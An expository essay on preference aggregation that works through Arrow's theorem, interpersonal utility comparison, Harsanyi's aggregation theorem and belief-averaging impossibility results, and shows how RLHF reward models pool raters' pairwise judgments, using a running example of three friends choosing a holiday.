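# Does averaging the preferences of people who differ destroy what is needed to decide?

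## What individual preferences contain and what an average keeps

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences, beliefs or answers into one ranking, score or choice. Electorates do it by voting, economic planners by adding up estimates of welfare, and AI developers by training a chatbot on the judgments of many human raters. Social choice theory studies the rules for doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and it grew rapidly in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

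Any such rule replaces a long record of who wants what with a much shorter summary. That is usually its purpose, but it causes a problem when the right choice depends on a detail the summary leaves out.

### Three friends, four kinds of average

Ana, Ben and Chloe must pick one destination for a shared holiday. A preference is a person's own evaluation of one option against another, as in "Ana prefers the coast to the mountains". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the claim that the coast is better in some impersonal sense. The table gives each friend's utility function, the numbers that represent how strongly that person wants each outcome.

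| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 7.00 | 6.67 |

Suppose first that the friends only rank the options and vote. The city beats each rival by two votes to one. It also wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option. The city scores four, the mountains three and the coast two. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, but here the common ones all pick the city.

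Rankings carry only ordinal information, which is the order in which a person prefers the options. Utilities also carry cardinal information, which is how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Economists long doubted that anyone could measure this, but Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed inferring it from choices between lotteries. Suppose Ana's best option, the coast, is set at 10 and her worst, the city, at 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the coast and a 20 per cent chance of the city, then the mountains get 8. The vote counted only that two people preferred the city and one preferred the mountains. On the numbers in the table, the mountains have a higher mean than the city, because Ana prefers them by 8 points while Ben and Chloe prefer the city by only 3 and 4, a total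 of 7.

Ana's 8 depends partly on her belief about the weather. Suppose dry mountains are worth 9 to her and wet ones 4, and she puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent. This 20 per cent is her prior, the probability she assigns before seeing new evidence. Her expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability, which gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. Ben reaches his 7 from utilities of 9 and 5 with a 50 per cent chance of rain, and Chloe reaches her 6 from 7 and 2 with a 20 per cent chance. If the friends averaged their forecasts too, they would get a 30 per cent chance of rain, which none of them believes.

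They could also ask about two options at a time and pool the answers. Two thirds of the answers favour the city over the mountains, two thirds the city over the coast, and two thirds the mountains over the coast. If nobody records who gave each answer, the record contains only those three fractions.

This assumes that the friends are answering the same question. But people also have normative preferences, which are preferences about what ought to be done. Ana would enjoy the coast most, yet she may think the group ought to go to the city because the last two trips suited her. A chatbot developer can likewise ask raters different questions, such as which output they prefer, whether most people would find an output offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that such questions treat raters variously as stand-ins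 for the designers, as sources of evidence about some fact, or as representatives with a say of their own. Pooling answers to several of these questions gives a number that doesn't measure the answer to any one of them.

The Pareto principle, which needs no averaging, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* applies a version of it to uncertain prospects, as John Harsanyi did to connect individual utilities to a moral ranking. The principle doesn't rank any of the three destinations above another, because Ana disagrees with the other two friends about every pair. It would rule out a fourth option, such as staying at home, if all three friends liked it less than the mountains.

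### Putting people on one scale

If we double every number in Ben's row, to 0, 14 and 20, he still ranks the options as before and accepts and refuses the same lotteries. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so both rows describe the same preferences. But the mean is now 9.33 for the mountains and 10 for the city, so the group's best option has changed even though nobody's preferences have.

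Moving Ben's zero point does no such harm, because adding 100 to his whole row raises all three means by 33.3 and leaves their order unchanged. Averaging does require a common unit, which means deciding how many points on Ben's scale equal one point on Ana's.

Sen turned this into a general method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice sets out. Each view about what people's welfare numbers mean implies that certain rescalings leave the information unchanged, and the group's ranking must stay the same under all of them. Adding up the numbers passes this test if everyone's must be stretched by the same factor, but fails if each person's may be stretched independently, as Ben's were just now. Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and on that view the means in the table have no meaning either. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic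 Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* starts with a similar concession, that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of intuitively comparable utilities had not survived criticism from economists in Pareto's tradition.

One possible fix, rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, also changes the answer. Chloe's 4, 6 and 10 become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the city then wins with a mean of 0.67 against 0.61 for the mountains. The fix also rests on the moral assumption that everyone's best option is equally valuable to them. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the objection with one person who is satisfied by a cheap meal and another who is satisfied only by caviar. It is not obvious that fairness requires counting the two meals as equal.

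*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on chatbot training, mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively difficult to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. If they are right, even the individual rows of the table are unreliable. A narrower and more common difficulty is that, even if every row is sound, no amount of data about how the friends choose for themselves will supply the exchange rate between rows. Someone has to decide it, on grounds such as need, fairness or a view of what welfare is.

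### When the missing part changes the decision

Every average loses information because different sets of preferences can produce the same result. Three people can each rank three options without ties in 6 ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. There are only 13 possible group rankings, even allowing for ties, so many combinations must share a result.

Losing information by averaging matters only if that information would have changed the decision, which depends on the standard the group means to use. The decision content of people's preferences and beliefs is the information needed to pick an option under a given standard. A summary keeps the decision content if any two populations with the same summary also have the same best option under that standard.

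If the standard is average utility, with a fixed list of options and an agreed unit, the mean utilities are enough to decide, because the standard depends on nothing else. Suppose another three friends get utilities of 5, 5 and 4 from the coast, 1, 10 and 10 from the mountains, and 6, 7 and 7 from the city. Their means match those in the first table, so the average standard favors the mountains for both groups. Maximin instead picks the option whose worst-off person does best. By that standard, Ana, Ben and Chloe should still go to the mountains, where nobody falls below 6, but the other group should go to the city, because the mountains leave one of them at 1. Someone who had only the means could not tell the two groups apart.

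| Standard | What people's scales must share | Summary that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | nothing | how often people prefer each option to the others |
| Average utility | the unit | mean utility of each option |
| Maximin | the levels | lowest utility under each option |
| Fewest people below zero | the zero point | number below zero under each option (ties aside) |

Coyne makes a related point about raters' labels. When raters disagree, a developer can record either the majority's yes or no, or the percentage who said yes. The majority's answer is often good enough when the raters stand in for the designers and their disagreements are mistakes, but it is a poor choice when the developer wants to learn a community's standards, because it leaves out the spread of opinion the developer is trying to measure.

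An aggregate can let a group down in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Majority voting may give no consistent ranking. With some sets of preferences, majorities could favour the city over the mountains, the mountains over the coast, and the coast over the city. Arrow's theorem extends this difficulty well beyond majority voting.

An average may give an internally consistent ranking that is wrong by the chosen standard. The Borda count put the city first, which is the wrong holiday if the friends had agreed to maximize average utility in the table's units. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which takes a population-level utility as the target for training, calls two utility functions ordinally consistent if they order every pair of options the same way. The Borda scores and the mean utilities are not ordinally consistent, because they rank the city and the mountains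 in opposite orders.

An average that identifies the best choice now may also be useless when circumstances change. Suppose the friends learn from a reliable forecast that it will rain. The mountains' score falls to 4 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 2 for Chloe, for a mean of 3.67, so the friends should switch to the city. They could not work this out from the earlier mean of 7.00, because it had already mixed three people's tastes with three people's forecasts. If instead Ana falls ill and stays behind, the city is the best choice for the other two, by 10 to 6.5, but this can't be worked out from the three means either. Nor can the friends use those means to evaluate a new option, such as a cabin by a lake.

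How much this last failure matters depends on the use. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) observes that social choice theorists usually assume a fixed set of voters and options and judge a rule by its formal properties or by the utility of the outcome. People who model preferences for AI judge their work by how well it generalises to all possible prompts and responses. Unlike an election, which is settled once, a chatbot has to handle a new case with every message.

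### How chatbot training pools answers

These questions arise in AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne calls the dominant method for fine-tuning language models on people's judgments. Coyne describes its simplest form in four steps.

1. People compare or rank several outputs of a language model.
2. If more than one person judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority.
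3. The developers fit a reward model, a program that assigns a single score to any possible output.
4. They train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a person picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

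P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, which is S-shaped. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

The formula doesn't take into account who gave each answer. A 90 per cent share can come from ten people who all prefer the same option but choose the other by mistake one time in ten, or from nine people who always choose that option and one who never does. The formula gives both groups the same gap of 2.2. Halpern and colleagues write that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that rejects this view and attributes disagreement to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as well as noise.

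Suppose a chatbot that recommends holidays learns only from Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each answer all three pairwise questions once, in line with their rankings. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for the city, 0 for the mountains and −0.47 for the coast. They predict that 62 per cent of answers favour the city over the mountains and 72 per cent favour the city over the coast. The true share is 67 per cent in both cases, so one set of scores cannot exactly reproduce even these nine answers. The scores rank the destinations in the same order as the Borda count, as they do in general under idealised conditions that Halpern and colleagues spell out. This order differs from the order of mean utilities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticises RLHF for "simply averaging preferences". That description is a little imprecise, because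 RLHF pools answers. Ana's 8-point preference for the mountains over the city counts as one answer, and so does Ben's 3-point preference for the city over the mountains.

The fourth step can then enlarge a small gap. Developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's average reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model recommended the city and the mountains equally often, a β of 1 makes the city about 1.6 times as likely as the mountains. A β of 10 makes it more than 100 times as likely, though the gap comes from one vote in three going the other way.

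Developers could instead estimate a separate reward for each person and combine the rewards afterwards, as one method in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) does. This keeps Ana's answers separate from Ben's, but the developers must still decide how many points of his reward are worth one of hers.

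## Majority votes over three options and what Arrow's theorem shows

Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes produced a consistent group ranking of city first, mountains second and coast last. Other voters, each with an equally sensible ranking, can fail to produce any group ranking. Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters and three options.

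| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A ranking is transitive if, whenever it places x above y and y above z, it also places x above z. All three voters have transitive rankings, but the majority preferences are not transitive.

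Whichever option this group chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. If the members vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, the order of the votes determines the outcome. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C. Arrow first required a transitive group ranking because he thought rational choice demanded it. The economist James Buchanan objected that this applies a standard for individuals to groups. According to the revised edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow then gave a different reason, that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it.

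Of the 216 ways in which three people can rank three options without ties, 12 produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6 per cent if all the combinations are equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Among 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022, only one, for a Minneapolis council seat, had a cycle. A typical election is therefore unlikely to have one, and the paradox matters more for what it suggests about how majority voting uses people's answers.

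### What happens to each voter's consistency

The mathematician Donald Saari (1998), in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, rebuilt the same three tallies from a different set of voters.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's voter 1 | A | B | A |
| Condorcet's voter 2 | B | B | C |
| Condorcet's voter 3 | A | C | C |
| Saari's voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Saari's voter 2 | A | B | C |
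| Saari's voter 3 | B | C | A |

In both groups A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. But each of Saari's voters is inconsistent. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while voter 3 has the opposite preference on each pair. A circular result is fair to this group because it matches what two of the three voters prefer. Majority voting counts each pair separately, without tracking who cast which vote, so it must give both groups the same result.

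Saari argues that pairwise counting discards the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. The method works equally well for people who can't put three options in order, so it can't guarantee a consistent result. He compares it to committees that each settle part of a question for the whole group without talking to one another, so that their decisions fit together only by luck.

This is persuasive, but in this small case the tallies still contain the rankings, apart from the voters' names. Suppose an election official has only the three tallies but knows that all three voters have transitive rankings. A transitive voter can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The tallies record six agreements from three voters, so each voter must agree with exactly two, and the official can work out that the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority voting produces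 a cycle because it never combines the tallies.

The Borda count does combine them. A gets two votes against B and one against C, for a total of three, and B and C also get three each. A three-way tie is a reasonable result when the voters have put each option first once, second once and last once. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same answers would also give the three options equal scores, since scores can't form a cycle. But applying the Borda count to the tallies of Saari's inconsistent voters gives the same tie. So a rule that uses the pairs together can avoid a cycle even if it can't distinguish the two groups.

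### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's question was whether any rule at all could turn rankings into a satisfactory group ranking. He fixed a list of options and a finite number of people, and considered every rule that takes each person's ranking and returns one for the group. His conditions, in the form now standard, are these:

1. *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. If people may rank options as equal, three people and three options give 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
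2. *A complete, transitive group ranking.* The rule compares every pair of options, perhaps declaring a tie, and never produces a cycle.
3. *Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
5. *No dictator.* There is no one person whose strict preferences the group follows in every case, whatever the others want.

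Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives an equivalent version, in which only dictatorships satisfy both Pareto and independence when ranking more than two options.

Majority voting meets every condition except the second. The Borda count fails only independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how with three ballots over four options: ABCD, BACD and BACD. Options earn four, three, two or one points according to their place on each ballot, so B beats A by 11 to 10. If voter 1 moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A wins. The group's ranking of A and B has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank the two. Voter 1, who wants A to win, therefore has a reason to submit a false ranking.

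### A proof in three steps

A standard proof assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions and relies on finding sets of voters who always get their way. A set is *decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, however the other voters rank them.

1. *Power over one pair spreads to all pairs.* Suppose that the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in a set G prefers x to y and everyone outside G prefers y to x. Take a third option, z. Let everyone in G rank x above y and y above z. Let everyone outside G place y above both x and z, and order x and z however they like. The group ranks x above y by our assumption and y above z by Pareto, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. Independence means that this result can't depend on where anyone put y, so G is decisive for x over z. Now let everyone in G rank z above x and x above y, while everyone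 outside places x below both y and z. The same reasoning makes G decisive for z over y. Repeating these two moves covers every pair.

2. *Any decisive set of two or more voters contains a smaller one.* Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive, so there is a set to start from. Split a decisive set into two parts, S and T. Let everyone in S rank the options ABC, everyone in T rank them BCA, and any remaining voters rank them CAB. S and T both prefer B to C, so the group does too. Suppose the group also ranks A above C. Only S wanted that, and everyone else wanted the opposite, so S alone is decisive for every pair by the argument in step 1. Suppose instead that the group ranks C above A or level with it. Then B is above C and C is at least as high as A, so B is above A. Only T wanted that, so T alone is decisive for every pair.

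3. *Keep splitting.* The number of voters is finite, so the process ends with one person who is decisive for every pair. That person is a dictator, which breaks the fifth condition.

Step 2 uses Condorcet's rankings. Under majority rule, any two of his three voters are decisive, and if majority rankings were always transitive, step 2 would give all the power to one of the two. Majority rule avoids a dictator only because its rankings can be intransitive. *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet’s Paradox* (2025) builds on this connection. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) gives another short proof based on pivotal voters, who can alter the result for some pair by changing their minds. If different people were pivotal for different pairs, the group ranking could become intransitive, so one person must be pivotal for every pair.

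### Which condition to give up

Relaxing transitivity does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that if a rule's strict group preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions still give power to an oligarchy. The group follows the oligarchs when they agree, and each oligarch can block a strict group preference that goes against their own. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) reviews further results of this kind and concludes that voting methods practical for electorates of many sizes have to weaken independence.

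Saari (2022) argues that failing independence means only that a voting method can't be broken down into separate contests between pairs, and that this isn't a defect. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, objects to calling the other options "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would have required the group's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Iain McLean defends independence, arguing that rules which violate it encourage voters to misreport their rankings, as in the four-option example.

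Saari amends Arrow's independence condition so that the group's ranking of two options can also depend on how many other options each voter places between them, a number he calls the intensity of the preference. The Borda count satisfies this amended condition along with Pareto and transitivity, and it is the only method of awarding points by rank that does.

But the name "intensity" overstates what Saari's measure captures. Ana prefers the mountains to the city by 8 points and Ben prefers the city to the mountains by 3, but neither ranks anything between the two, so the measure is zero for both. His repair restores each person's full ranking, but not the strengths of preference, which were never on the ballot.

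### Whether the theorem makes averages meaningless

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem covers only rules that take rankings as their input, so it doesn't support the broader conclusion that any average of people's preferences is meaningless.

Once people's utilities have a common unit, their mean meets all five conditions, suitably restated. We can calculate it for any set of utilities, and it always gives a transitive ranking because numbers are ordered. If everyone gets more utility from x than from y, x has the higher mean. We can compare x with y without looking at z, and no single person always decides the result.

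Arrow excluded this option at the start because he thought that nobody could meaningfully compare different people's utilities, and so he saw no use for information about how strongly people felt. Dourado, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, reproduces Arrow's statement of his result, which begins "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". The theorem therefore assumes that different people's utilities can't be compared, so citing it as proof that they can't is circular.

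Sen extended Arrow's framework to find out which additional information would help. He first found that giving the rule everyone's utilities does not help if each person's scale can have its own zero point and unit.

The holiday table shows why if we compare only the mountains and the city. Ana's utilities for them are 8 and 0, and dividing by 8 turns these into 1 and 0 without changing her preferences. Subtracting 7 and dividing by 3 turns Ben's 7 and 10 into 0 and 1, and Chloe's 6 and 10 can be rescaled to 0 and 1 in a similar way. This leaves two votes for the city and one for the mountains. Ana's utility for the coast would show that the gap between the mountains and the city covers 80 per cent of her range, but under the independence condition we can't use the coast to rank the other two. With separate scales and this condition, the utilities therefore reduce to the rankings Arrow started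 with, and his proof applies again.

We can escape Arrow's impossibility result by comparing welfare between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice describes three kinds of comparison, each of which is enough. If we can compare gains and losses, we can add up utilities. If we can compare levels, we can use maximin. If we can only tell who falls below some threshold, such as a poverty line, we can choose the option that leaves the fewest people below it and break ties using a fixed person's preference.

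Adding up utilities requires the exchange rate that the friends had to agree on. Maximin doesn't, but we still have to say who is worse off. A threshold rule requires the least information, but it is crude because it gives no weight to lifting a very poor person almost to the threshold.

How hard it is to compare people also depends on what is measured. Pleasure is hard to compare because each person feels only their own. People's resources, or what they are able to do and be, are easier to compare, but a planner who uses these measures is no longer relying only on what people want.

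Even full information about both levels and gains doesn't single out one rule. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that adding a few further conditions leaves only two broad types of rule. One of those conditions is that a person who will be best off anyway shouldn't always get their way. The remaining moral choice is between adding up utilities, except perhaps in breaking ties, and using maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person and so on up the scale.

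Elections differ from a planner's study of people's welfare in that ballots usually contain only rankings. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* argues that comparing voters' utilities is nevertheless a legitimate way to evaluate voting rules too. That seems right as far as evaluation goes, since an observer can ask how much utility a voting rule delivers even if the rule uses only rankings.

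Grades are a possible middle course. Suppose that, in Condorcet's example, the voters grade the options instead of ranking them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | excellent | good | poor |
| Voter 2 | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Voter 3 | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | acceptable |

The median is the middle grade when we put an option's grades in order. B wins, even though the grades imply the same rankings that produced the cycle. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow came to accept that grading is different, and said in a 2012 interview, "This changes the nature of voting."

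Grading compares different people's preferences through a shared vocabulary, so it works only if "good" means much the same to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if voters may differ widely in where they set their thresholds, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

### Preferences along a line

The other solution keeps the ballots as they are and relies on voters' preferences having something in common. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is 20 per cent will probably prefer 30 per cent to 40.

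The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama ranks cold first, then warm, then hot. Baby ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold. Majority voting therefore ranks warm first, then hot, then cold, with no cycle.

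Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. With an even number of voters, tied votes can still upset the ranking.

Condorcet's voters can't fit on such a line. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one of three options last, but each option is last for one of these voters (C for voter 1, A for voter 2 and B for voter 3). Sen showed that a weaker form of agreement also rules out cycles. For every three options, the voters need only agree that a particular one is not the best, or not second, or not the worst.

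How often real preferences are like this is an open question. One hypothesis is that discussion helps by getting people to see a decision as a choice along one dimension, such as cost. Polls that recorded participants' rankings before and after group deliberation are consistent with this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice says more evidence is needed. Saari objects to restricting what voters may prefer in order to rescue a method of counting he considers crude.

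Ana, Ben and Chloe have single-peaked preferences, because when the options are ordered coast, mountains, city, nobody ranks the middle one last. Their majority votes therefore produced a coherent ranking instead of going in a circle. The city wins because it is the median voter's favourite. But that ranking didn't take into account how much Ana stood to lose, and the mountains had the higher mean utility on the scale the friends agreed to use.

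### What the ballots lack and what the count discards

Condorcet's example shows exactly where the two losses occur. Suppose the three voters accept a common scale for their utilities, and voter 1's utility for B is either 8 or 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 or 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 6.00 or 3.67 | 4.33 |

B has the highest mean if voter 1 gives it an 8, and A does if voter 1 gives it a 1, but the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB in both cases. If the group's standard is average utility, the information needed to decide is missing before any aggregation starts, because a ranking shows neither how strong a preference is nor how its strength compares with that of other people's preferences. No voting rule can recover this information from these ballots.

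The other loss happens during the count. Suppose two voters rank the options ABC and CBA, and another two rank them BAC and CAB. Within each pair of voters, every pairwise vote is a 1–1 tie. If the standard is to avoid giving anyone their last choice, the first pair should pick B and the second pair should pick A. The complete ballots are enough to decide this, but the pairwise tallies are not, because they don't record which preferences came from the same person.

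Majority voting discards further information by deciding each pair of options from that pair's tally alone, even when the tallies together would reveal more. Arrow's independence condition requires every voting rule to decide each pair separately, including rules that track who cast each vote. Keeping whole ballots and dropping the independence condition avoids the information loss in counting. But the ballots themselves leave out how strongly people feel. Including that requires collecting new information and deciding how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

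## Two people who accept the same gamble for opposite reasons

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports adding up people's utilities without first assuming that anyone can compare one person's welfare with another's. It covers lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as bets on a fair roulette wheel. When people disagree about the probabilities, the theorem's assumptions conflict, and averaging can rule out a gamble that everyone wants.

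### Why agreed probabilities lead to a weighted sum

Harsanyi considered a group of people and a planner who acts for them. His theorem, as stated in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015), assumes that everyone, including the planner, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever all the individuals do. The planner's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant.

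An example with two people, Ann and Bob, shows why. Suppose outcome X is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, Y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and Z is worth 0 to both. The planner's own utilities are 3 for X, 2 for Y and 0 for Z. A fourth outcome, W, is worth 0.4 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of X, a 50 per cent chance of Y and a 10 per cent chance of Z is worth the same to each of them as W. Both are therefore indifferent between the lottery and W, and the version of the Pareto principle that covers indifference requires the planner to be indifferent too. The planner's utility for W must then be 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2. By the same reasoning, the planner's utility for any other outcome is three times Ann's utility plus twice Bob's.

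Harsanyi's assumptions don't determine the weights of 3 and 2, which play the same role as the exchange rate the three friends on holiday had to agree on. Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could choose different weights for each set of preferences. If there are at least as many people as outcomes and the weights may be negative, almost any group utility function is some weighted sum of the individual ones, so the formula alone rules out very little.

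The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum takes no account of whether people's chances are fair. Suppose a planner weights Ann and Bob equally and has a prize that only one of them can have, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Tossing a coin and handing the prize to Ann both give an expected total of 1, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

Zuber shows that Harsanyi's weighted sum also follows when the probabilities are people's own judgments rather than known odds, like those of a roulette wheel, as long as everyone's judgments are the same.

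### A gamble that both accept and the averages reject

Suppose Ann and Bob can take a joint gamble on whether some event s occurs. If either refuses, both get 0. They have agreed on a common unit for their utilities.

| | Probability of s | Utility if s occurs | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.70 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Planner using averages | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |

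Ann's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.70, and Bob's is the same because his numbers mirror hers, so both want to accept. A planner who averages their probabilities and their utilities expects −0.10 and refuses. A different forecast wouldn't change the planner's decision, because the gamble lowers the pair's total utility by 0.2 whether or not s occurs.

The gap between the mean of the two expected utilities, 0.70, and the planner's −0.10 has an exact formula. For each state, write every person's probability as the group average plus a deviation, and do the same for utility. Multiplying the two gives the product of the averages, two terms that each contain one deviation, and the product of the deviations. When we average over people, the terms with one deviation vanish, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains of the deviations is the covariance, which is positive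 when people who think a state more likely than average also gain more than average in it. Adding up over states gives

mean expected utility = Σ (mean probability × mean utility) + Σ covariance(probability, utility).

For the state in which s occurs, Ann's probability is 0.4 above the average and her utility is 1 above it, while Bob's probability is 0.4 below the average and his utility is 1 below it. The covariance is (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) / 2 = 0.40. It is also 0.40 for the state in which s doesn't occur. The two covariances add up to 0.80, and −0.10 + 0.80 = 0.70.

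The covariance is zero if everyone has the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or if the gamble gives everyone the same utilities. Otherwise, it can't be worked out from the averages. Suppose Ann and Bob swap beliefs but keep their utilities, so that she gives s a probability of 0.1 and he gives it 0.9. Every number in the planner's row stays the same, but Ann and Bob now each expect −0.90 and refuse. The planner therefore can't tell from the averages whether both people want the gamble or both want to avoid it.

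The group rule that the economist Yves Sprumont proposed in 2019 includes the covariance, because it adds up the expected utilities calculated from each person's own beliefs. Brandl's rule leaves the covariance out, because it averages the beliefs first and then calculates everyone's expected utility from that average.

### Two impossibility results

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that it affects every rule of a broad type. By Brandl's account, they assumed that individuals maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and looked for a way of choosing options for the group that meets four conditions:

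1. The choice maximises expected utility for some group probabilities and some group utility function.
2. The group's probabilities depend only on individuals' probabilities, and its utility function only on individuals' utility functions.
3. The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one.
4. Nobody can dictate the group's probabilities.

No method meets all four conditions. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that a similar problem remains even if we drop the second condition and let the planner consider beliefs and utilities together. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) summarises the theorem. The theorem applies when the individuals and the planner all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, which means that each acts as if maximising expected utility with their own probabilities. It also requires that any event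 a person thinks possible divides into smaller events that the person also thinks possible, and that people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, in a technical sense.

The result depends on the version of the Pareto principle. If the planner only has to follow unanimous strict preferences, the planner must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utility function. No planner can satisfy the stronger version, which requires the planner to prefer an option whenever at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

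Suppose a prize matters only to Ann, and she and Bob agree on the odds of a wheel. Ann puts s at 90 per cent, so she would rather get the prize if s occurs than have an 85 per cent chance of it on the wheel. Bob doesn't care either way, so the planner must like the bet on s at least as much as the wheel. If the planner gives Ann's utility any weight, the planner must therefore put s at 85 per cent or more. Repeating the comparison with chances just below and just above 90 per cent shows that the planner must adopt Ann's exact figure. But by the same argument, a prize that matters only to Bob forces the planner to put s at 10 per cent. The planner can't adopt both figures, so must give either Ann's or Bob's utility zero weight. The stronger Pareto principle rules out zero weights, so there is no solution.

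Relaxing the planner's standard of rationality doesn't solve the problem either. Zuber examines a large family of preferences, including many alternatives to expected utility, and finds that consistent aggregation still requires everyone to maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

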